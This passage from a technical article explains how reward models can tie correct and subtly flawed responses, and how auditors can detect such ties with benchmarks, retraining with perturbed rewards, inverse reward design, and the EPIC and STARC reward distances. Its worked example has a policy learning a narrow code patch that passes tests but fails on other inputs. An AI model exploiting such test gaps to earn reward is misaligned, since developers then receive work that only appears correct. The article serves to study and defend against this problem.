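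The subset mainly tests whether a reward model gives nearly equal scores to answers that are known to be equally good. It will catch a model that gives a right and a wrong colour the same score, since that breaks the first condition. But it has no pairs like the two patches, whose false tie involves a fault that is hard to see. Scores on ties also correlated less than scores on most other subsets with how well a reward model picked the best of 16 answers on standard benchmarks. Malik and colleagues explain that those benchmarks don't measure this skill. The correlations therefore can't show whether a good score leads to better behaviour elsewhere.

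The benchmark's other subsets do record some false ties. Their questions usually have one correct answer and three wrong ones. A judge that gives the correct answer and one wrong answer the same top rating earns half a point, while a three-way tie earns 0.33 and a four-way tie 0.25. Such fractions make up about 2% of the entries in Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reward Modeling*, a public record of results for 188 systems. These ties can't be seen in an average score, since a judge that always rated all four answers equally would score 25%, the same as one that guessed. An audit should report tied, right and wrong choices separately.

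### Predicting which ties will matter

A false tie is most worrying if training could produce either of the tied behaviours and the difference between them would show up under later conditions. The most direct check is to train the policy again and compare how the two versions behave on stress prompts, which are chosen so that the tied behaviours should lead to different responses.

Testing whether small changes in reward alter behaviour takes two sets of training runs. In one, only the random seed changes, which shows how much behaviour varies when the reward stays the same. In the other, the reward also changes, but by no more than its usual noise, for example because the developer swaps in a reward model trained from a different seed. If behaviour differs more between the two sets than within each set, the change in reward is probably responsible. Xu's experiments did not include the set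 in which only the seed changes.

Comparing training runs with different seeds can miss a bad outcome if there are too few runs. If a tie leads to bad behaviour in half of runs, five runs will include at least one bad outcome 97% of the time. If it does so in one run in ten, five runs will include one only 41% of the time, and a 95% chance takes 29 runs. Even if all the seeds agree, there may still be a tie, since all the runs start from the same reference policy.

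A more targeted test gives one kind of response a tiny bonus in one training run and the other kind the same bonus in another. If behaviour differs substantially between the runs, the original reward did little to determine the choice. This test can reveal a tie even when runs with different seeds all settle on the same behaviour, but the developer has to know which two behaviours to compare.

Accuracy on held-out comparisons is a cheaper measure, but it can't replace these experiments. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models on data with different shares of the labels flipped. They treated each one in turn as the true reward and the other nine as imperfect copies, which gave 90 pairs. They then measured how much of the possible improvement a policy achieved when it trained on the copy:

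(true reward after training on the copy − true reward at the start) / (true reward after training on the true reward − true reward at the start).

In experiments by Wen and colleagues, more accurate copies of a reward model generally led to better policies, with a rank correlation of 0.75 for best-of-n sampling and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. But copies with similar accuracy sometimes led to quite different results. This is only indirect evidence about ties, because the study didn't measure them and its reward models differed by more than a small perturbation. The stronger correlation for best-of-n sampling suggests a first check that takes less compute than retraining. A developer can sample many responses once, let each version of the reward pick the best, and retrain only for the prompts where the picks differ in ways that matter.

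### Treating the reward as evidence

An alternative to retraining a policy is to ask which other rewards the designer might have meant. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a written reward as evidence about the intended one. It assumes that a designer is more likely to write a reward that produces better behaviour in the training environment. Two possible intended rewards that would lead to the same behaviour there therefore explain the written reward equally well.

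In their example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly while staying off the grass. She tests it on grass and dirt, but the robot later encounters lava. Suppose the intended reward gives each feature, such as steps on grass or steps on lava, a weight in the vector w. The robot's belief about w is

P(w | written reward) ∝ P(w) × exp(k w · φ) / Z(w).

P(w) is the robot's initial belief about w, φ is the average amount of each feature in the behaviour that the written reward produces in training, k reflects how skilled the robot assumes the designer to be, and Z(w) adjusts for how well the other rewards she could have written would have done. The training environment contains no lava, so the lava weight has no effect on w · φ or Z(w). If the robot's initial belief about the lava weight was independent of the other weights, that belief does not change.

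Uncertainty alone doesn't make the robot avoid lava. Suppose reaching the target is worth 10, a detour reduces the reward by 3, and the robot assigns equal probability to a lava step being worth −10, 0 or +10.

| Route | Lava worth −10 | Lava worth 0 | Lava worth +10 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Across one lava square | 0 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Around the lava | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

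A robot that maximises average reward crosses the lava, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues combine their method with cautious planning. The robot then maximises its worst-case reward and goes around the lava.

Another of their examples is even closer to a reward tie. In training, two sensors always agree about what is grass and what is a target, so a reward based on either one produces the same behaviour. In the test environment, one sensor classifies some squares as grass and the other classifies them as targets. A robot that takes the written reward literally goes to those squares, while one that uses inverse reward design goes to a target that both sensors detect.

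The method can identify features whose value the training environment left open, and a cautious robot can then avoid depending on them. Its conclusions depend on its assumptions. According to *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), the robot has to know the written reward, the set of rewards the designer could have written, and how an agent would behave under each. This is manageable in a grid of squares. For a language model, nobody can list everything its developers might have wanted, and computing Z(w) would mean working out the behaviour that each possible reward produces.

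### What more data could settle

Before collecting more of a particular kind of data, a developer can check whether it could resolve the ambiguity. Skalse and colleagues worked out what each kind of data leaves undetermined about a reward, even when the data is unlimited. The table gives four of their results.

| Unlimited data | What stays undetermined |
|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of short stretches of behaviour | Rewards for events that can't happen in the environment |
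| Noisy comparisons of complete runs | Rewards for events that no run can reach, and some shaping |
| The choice probabilities of an expert who makes occasional mistakes | How reward divides among an action's possible outcomes, and shaping |
| All the optimal policies | Everything except which actions are best |

Shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from situation s to situation s′, where Φ can be any function of the situation. Over a complete run, the added terms cancel except for one that depends only on the starting point, so shaping never changes which policy is best.

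Noisy comparisons can contain more information than consistent ones. If judges follow the Bradley-Terry model, how often they disagree shows how large a difference is, while consistent judges reveal only the order. Suppose each run ends in one of three outcomes, worth 0, 1 and 2 under one reward and 0, 1 and 10 under another. Consistent judges would rank the outcomes the same way under both. But under the first reward, an action that always leads to the middle outcome ties with an even gamble between the other two, while under the second it is worth four points less. Noisy comparisons could distinguish the two rewards if the noise follows the Bradley-Terry model.

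Skalse and colleagues also prove that combining two kinds of data reduces the ambiguity if each resolves something the other doesn't. Most kinds of data from the same environment leave similar ambiguities, so Skalse and colleagues suggest collecting data from several environments. That fits the CoinRun results, where moving the coin in a few levels helped a great deal.

These proofs can show that a certain kind of data will never be enough, which could save a developer from collecting it. They don't identify which responses are tied in a particular dataset, and they assume unlimited data from judges or experts who behave exactly as the model predicts.

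### Measuring the distance between two rewards

If a developer has two reward functions, perhaps an old reward model and its replacement, a single number can summarise how much they differ. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced the most widely known measure, EPIC. It first removes the effect of shaping from both rewards, then computes their correlation ρ over a chosen set of transitions. The distance is

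√((1 − ρ) / 2),

which is 0 for a perfect correlation and 1 for a perfect negative one. As *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) notes, shaping a reward, multiplying it by a positive number or adding a constant leaves the distance unchanged, because none of these changes the best policy.

EPIC compares two reward functions without training a policy, and it gives an upper bound on how much reward a policy that is optimal for one can lose under the other. In experiments, a learned reward's EPIC distance from the true reward also predicted how well policies trained on the learned reward performed, even in new environments.

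There can be a serious tie even when the distance is small. Suppose half of a set of patches fail the tests, 49% are general and 1% are narrow. The training reward is 0 for a failing patch and 1 for any other, while the true values are 0, 1 and 0.6. The correlation between the training reward and the true value is 0.997, and the distance is only 0.04. But a policy that always writes the narrow patch is optimal for the training reward and gets 40% less true value than one that always writes the general patch. If narrow patches made up half of the passing ones, the distance would be 0.17. The distance therefore depends on how often the worse of the tied responses appear in the auditor's sample, and training may make rare responses common.

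Ignoring scale can also be a disadvantage. Doubling every reward leaves the distance at 0, but under a fixed KL penalty it has the same effect as halving β. At β = 0.01, a lead of 0.01 multiplies the odds by 2.7 before the doubling and by 7.4 after it.

EPIC also has more technical problems. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that its first step can require evaluating a learned reward on transitions unlike its training data, where the values may be badly wrong. *STARC* (2023) proves that no distance built like EPIC is "sound", meaning roughly that a small distance doesn't guarantee a small loss relative to what is at stake. As a simplified example, suppose one reward gives +1 to action A and −1 to action B, a second reward does the reverse, and both include the same random payment, which has a standard deviation of 10 and which neither action can influence.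 The correlation between the two rewards is 0.98 and the distance about 0.1, even though the best action under one is the worst under the other.

*STARC* proposes distances that avoid this problem by taking the environment's transitions into account. A small distance is then a guarantee about that environment, and Skalse and colleagues' results show why the guarantee may not hold in another. All of these distances also need a second reward to compare with. They can show whether a replacement reward model departs from the old one, but not whether either matches what the designers want, unless the designers already have a trustworthy reward.

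### An audit of the two patches

The procedure below combines these methods, but it is not an established standard. The last column applies it to the narrow and general patches from the earlier example, assuming a policy that writes the narrow patch three times as often as the general one.

| Step | What the auditor does | Result for the patches |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Sample | Collects prompts from training and from expected use, with several responses to each | Six narrow patches and two general ones |
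| 2. Find ties | Counts exact ties and runs equivalence tests on the highest-scoring responses | All eight patches earn 1, so all 28 pairs tie |
| 3. Sort the ties | Uses extra tests, independent judges and controlled edits | The two kinds of patch give different outputs on about 8 of 20 new inputs |
| 4. Estimate the harm | Multiplies the chance of the worse response by the share of inputs on which it fails | 0.75 × 0.4 = 30 percentage points |
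| 5. Disturb the reward | Retrains with new seeds and with small bonuses | The share of narrow patches ranges from 52% to 89% |
| 6. Repair and repeat | Adds the missing distinction to the reward, then starts again | With a test of the other kind of input, the narrow patch earns 0 |

In step 3, the auditor draws the 20 new inputs from those the software is likely to receive. The chance that none of them reveals a difference is 0.6²⁰, or about 1 in 27,000. The auditor then checks the differing outputs against the bug report and finds that the general patch is right. Of the 28 ties, the 12 between a narrow and a general patch are false.

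Step 5 assumes a KL penalty of β = 0.01 and training that reaches the best policy. A bonus of 0.01 for the narrow patch raises its odds from 3:1 to about 8:1, and accuracy on later inputs is 64%. The same bonus for the general patch lowers the narrow patch's odds to about 1.1:1, and accuracy is 79%. If the reward had already favoured the general patch by 0.1, the narrow patch's probability would have stayed below 0.1% with either bonus.

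The repair in step 6 removes this tie but may create another. A policy could learn to write a patch that handles both kinds of input in the tests but fails on some other kind, so the auditor has to start again. If nobody can write a suitable test, developers could choose a tie-breaker deliberately or have a person review the affected responses. They could also leave the tie alone if the estimate in step 4 is small enough.

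In a real audit, the share of inputs on which a patch fails is usually unknown, and expected use is a guess. The responses that tie will also change as the policy learns, so an audit of an early version may miss ties among the final version's responses.

### How many prompts an audit needs

Rare ties are easy to miss. If a share p of prompts contains a consequential tie, the chance that n random prompts include at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 95% gives

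n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), or roughly 3/p.

The last column of the table allows for an audit that recognises only half of the consequential ties it encounters.

| Prompts with a consequential tie | Prompts needed | If the audit recognises half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 598 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 5,990 |
| 1 in 100,000 | About 300,000 | About 600,000 |

An auditor who checks 3,000 random prompts and finds no ties can conclude, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 prompts contain a tie the audit would recognise. A service that answers ten million prompts a day could still receive nearly 10,000 that contain one.

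Auditors can test fewer prompts if they choose ones where consequential ties seem likely. If such ties occur in 1 in 50 of the chosen prompts, 149 prompts are enough for a 95% chance of including at least one. But auditors have to guess which prompts to choose, and the result doesn't show how common these ties are in ordinary use.

Sampling more prompts helps an audit tell two models apart only if their outputs differ on some of those prompts. Otherwise, any score based on the outputs will be the same for both. For example, a CoinRun agent that seeks the coin and one that runs to the end of the level would look the same on a million levels with the coin at the far right. Telling such models apart requires inputs on which they behave differently, or evidence beyond their outputs, such as how they process the input internally.
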